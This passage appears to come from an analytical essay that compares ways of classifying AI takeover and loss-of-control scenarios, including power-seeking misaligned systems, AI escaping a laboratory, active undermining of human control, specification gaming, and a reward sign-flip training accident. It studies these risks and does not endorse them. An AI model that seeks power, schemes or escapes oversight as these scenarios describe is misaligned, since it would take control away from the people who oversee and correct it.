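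Part one of "What failure looks like" is a takeover by Clarke and Martin's definition, although the word suggests a coup and nobody in part one plans the takeover or carries it out on a particular day. "Takeover" can also mean that people use obedient AI to take power. An author who wants to prevent that might reasonably oppose making AI systems more obedient to their owners, which would be an odd response to most of the other scenarios.

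"Multipolar" can sound safe or dangerous, depending on the writer. Cotton-Barratt and Ord see some advantages in an outcome with many winners. In the short term, it would probably keep the balance of power closer to what it is now, and it would be less vulnerable to a treacherous turn by one system. Critch uses the same word for stories in which everybody dies. The two views are compatible, because having many systems protects people if one turns on them but doesn't protect them from competition among all the systems.

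The number of winners also depends on how an author counts. Kokotajlo points out that a successful coalition is, in a sense, another project, so a world run by an alliance of ten companies could be unipolar. He thinks it would be less accurate to call the whole world economy one project that has already won, because almost everyone takes part in the economy but only a few people would control a coalition's AI. It may help to ask how many decision-makers could act without the others' permission.

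### Three texts that fit badly

*Catastrophe through Chaos* is a personal post from January 2025 by a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. He used to expect something like *What failure looks like*, but with AI systems scheming against people much earlier. He now expects a messier catastrophe, in which no single thing clearly went wrong. AI makes the stakes very high and advances so quickly that people don't have time to agree on good solutions, and they stumble into one of many possible disasters. He presents this as his median scenario only for the case where a catastrophe happens.

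Most of the six questions have no definite answer here. The crisis is fast, but an AI, a government or nobody might be in control afterwards. Aligning each system could prevent some of the possible disasters, but might not prevent a war between countries that both have obedient AI. Stopping one project might give everyone more time, or it might put a less careful project in the lead.

*Catastrophe through Chaos* leaves so many of these questions open that it's better to read it as a claim about the conditions that make several scenarios more likely, not as a takeover scenario itself. The questions still help show what changed in the author's thinking. *What failure looks like* explains how particular mechanisms lead to disaster, so a critic can attack those mechanisms, whereas a critic of *Catastrophe through Chaos* would have to argue that people can cope with many urgent problems at once.

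*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, published in March 2026, argues that people who study AI risk spend too little time on disasters caused by extreme incompetence. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) One of its examples is an accident at OpenAI. Human raters were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to respond to every prompt with the most explicit text it could write. The team was asleep and didn't notice until the training run had finished.

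By Clarke and Martin's variables, this is outer misalignment, since the model learned exactly what the faulty objective rewarded. That puts it in the same category as the police force that learns to hide crime, though the two failures have little else in common. It's hard to write an objective for a police force that captures everything people want, whereas OpenAI's team had a usable objective and accidentally reversed it in the code. An automatic alarm, or someone awake to monitor the training, would have helped more than better theories of human values.

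The six questions also don't cover how competent the people are, although this could affect every story. A superintelligence might need great skill to escape from a careful laboratory, but much less if somebody has already connected it to the internet and given it a credit card. A story that looks implausible because the machine has to do something astonishing may become more plausible if a person makes a huge mistake instead. The example isn't a takeover, because the model only wrote text and the team could delete it.

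The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts and backed by about thirty governments, fits the questions better. Its January 2025 edition used "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing AI properly because they trust it too much or can't follow its decisions.

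This distinction is close to the question of whether machines seized control or people handed it over. It doesn't settle which scenario is meant, because a passive loss could be the Production Web or part one of *What failure looks like*, and an active one could be part two, brain-in-a-box or a soft takeoff. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a passive loss turns into an active one. The broad categories suit a report for governments that disagree about which danger is most likely, but anyone who cites the report in support of a particular scenario has to get the speed, the number of winners and the cause from another source.

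### Other ways of sorting

*Clarifying AI X-risk*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, sorts scenarios by technical cause and by the route from that cause to catastrophe. The cause may be specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation, or both. In specification gaming, a system exploits flaws in the feedback people give it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that works in training but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. The route is either power-seeking by misaligned AI or the interaction of many systems.

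This classification allows for mixed causes, which is useful because Christiano doubts that there is a clear line between a system with a flawed proxy goal and one whose goal was never the proxy. It also separates the Production Web, where interactions between systems cause much of the harm, from part two of *What failure looks like*, where the systems seek power. But it doesn't include speed, so it may group part two with the inner-misaligned version of brain-in-a-box, since both involve power-seeking systems with unintended goals. A government planning its response would want to keep them apart, because it might have ten years to prepare for part two but only a few days for brain-in-a-box.

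In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sorted large-scale harms by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together, and whether they did it deliberately. Their categories include harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, harm that is bigger or worse than the developers expected, harm that a company knowingly causes because it doesn't care enough to stop, and the use of AI as a weapon by criminals or states.

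The Production Web fits Critch and Russell's category of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. They also distinguish a company that didn't foresee a disaster from one that foresaw it and carried on. Clarke and Martin's variables don't capture that difference, which would matter a great deal in court. But both parts of *What failure looks like* could fall into Critch and Russell's category of harm that was worse than expected, since in each part people deploy useful systems that later turn out to be dangerous. An engineer deciding whether to repair the objective or look for hidden goals would need to tell the two parts apart.

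The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden and usually involves a superintelligence, as in brain-in-a-box. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. Martin's "compounding disasters" scenario is similar.

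Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks corrects the habit of treating every serious risk as sudden. It is less helpful for part two of *What failure looks like*, where a long build-up ends with AI systems choosing to act. The distinction also covers more than takeovers, because a society could collapse under accumulated damage and leave no AI in charge. *Catastrophe through Chaos* is easier to place under this distinction than among the takeover scenarios, although its crisis builds quickly.

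### Where a takeover begins to look tolerable

A reader of Clarke and Martin objected that sorting only the bad outcomes hides how close some of them are to good ones. He compared the flash economy with Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which imagines advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single agent with its own plans. He thought the two probably lie on a continuum, because AI systems in an economy get ahead by providing services that others will pay for, which gives them a reason to learn to cooperate over time. He also thought researchers might learn more about coexistence if they spent less time imagining disasters.

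Martin accepted that such a world might stay good if people could keep correcting the AI, but he expected most outcomes to fall clearly on one side or the other. He also rejected the comparison with earlier fears about big companies, because power-seeking AI would be a specific reason for those problems to keep getting worse, though he didn't think today's technology companies were worse than past monopolies.

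That reply depends on the systems seeking power, which is part of what the reader doubts. If they don't, nothing obvious pushes the middle cases towards either end, and people might live for a long time with AI that serves them fairly well and occasionally ignores them. The early years can't settle the matter either, because the flash economy and a good future with AI could both start with free houses. Whether people can still change the arrangement would be more informative. If voters decide to tax or close some automated companies, and it happens, they haven't lost control yet.
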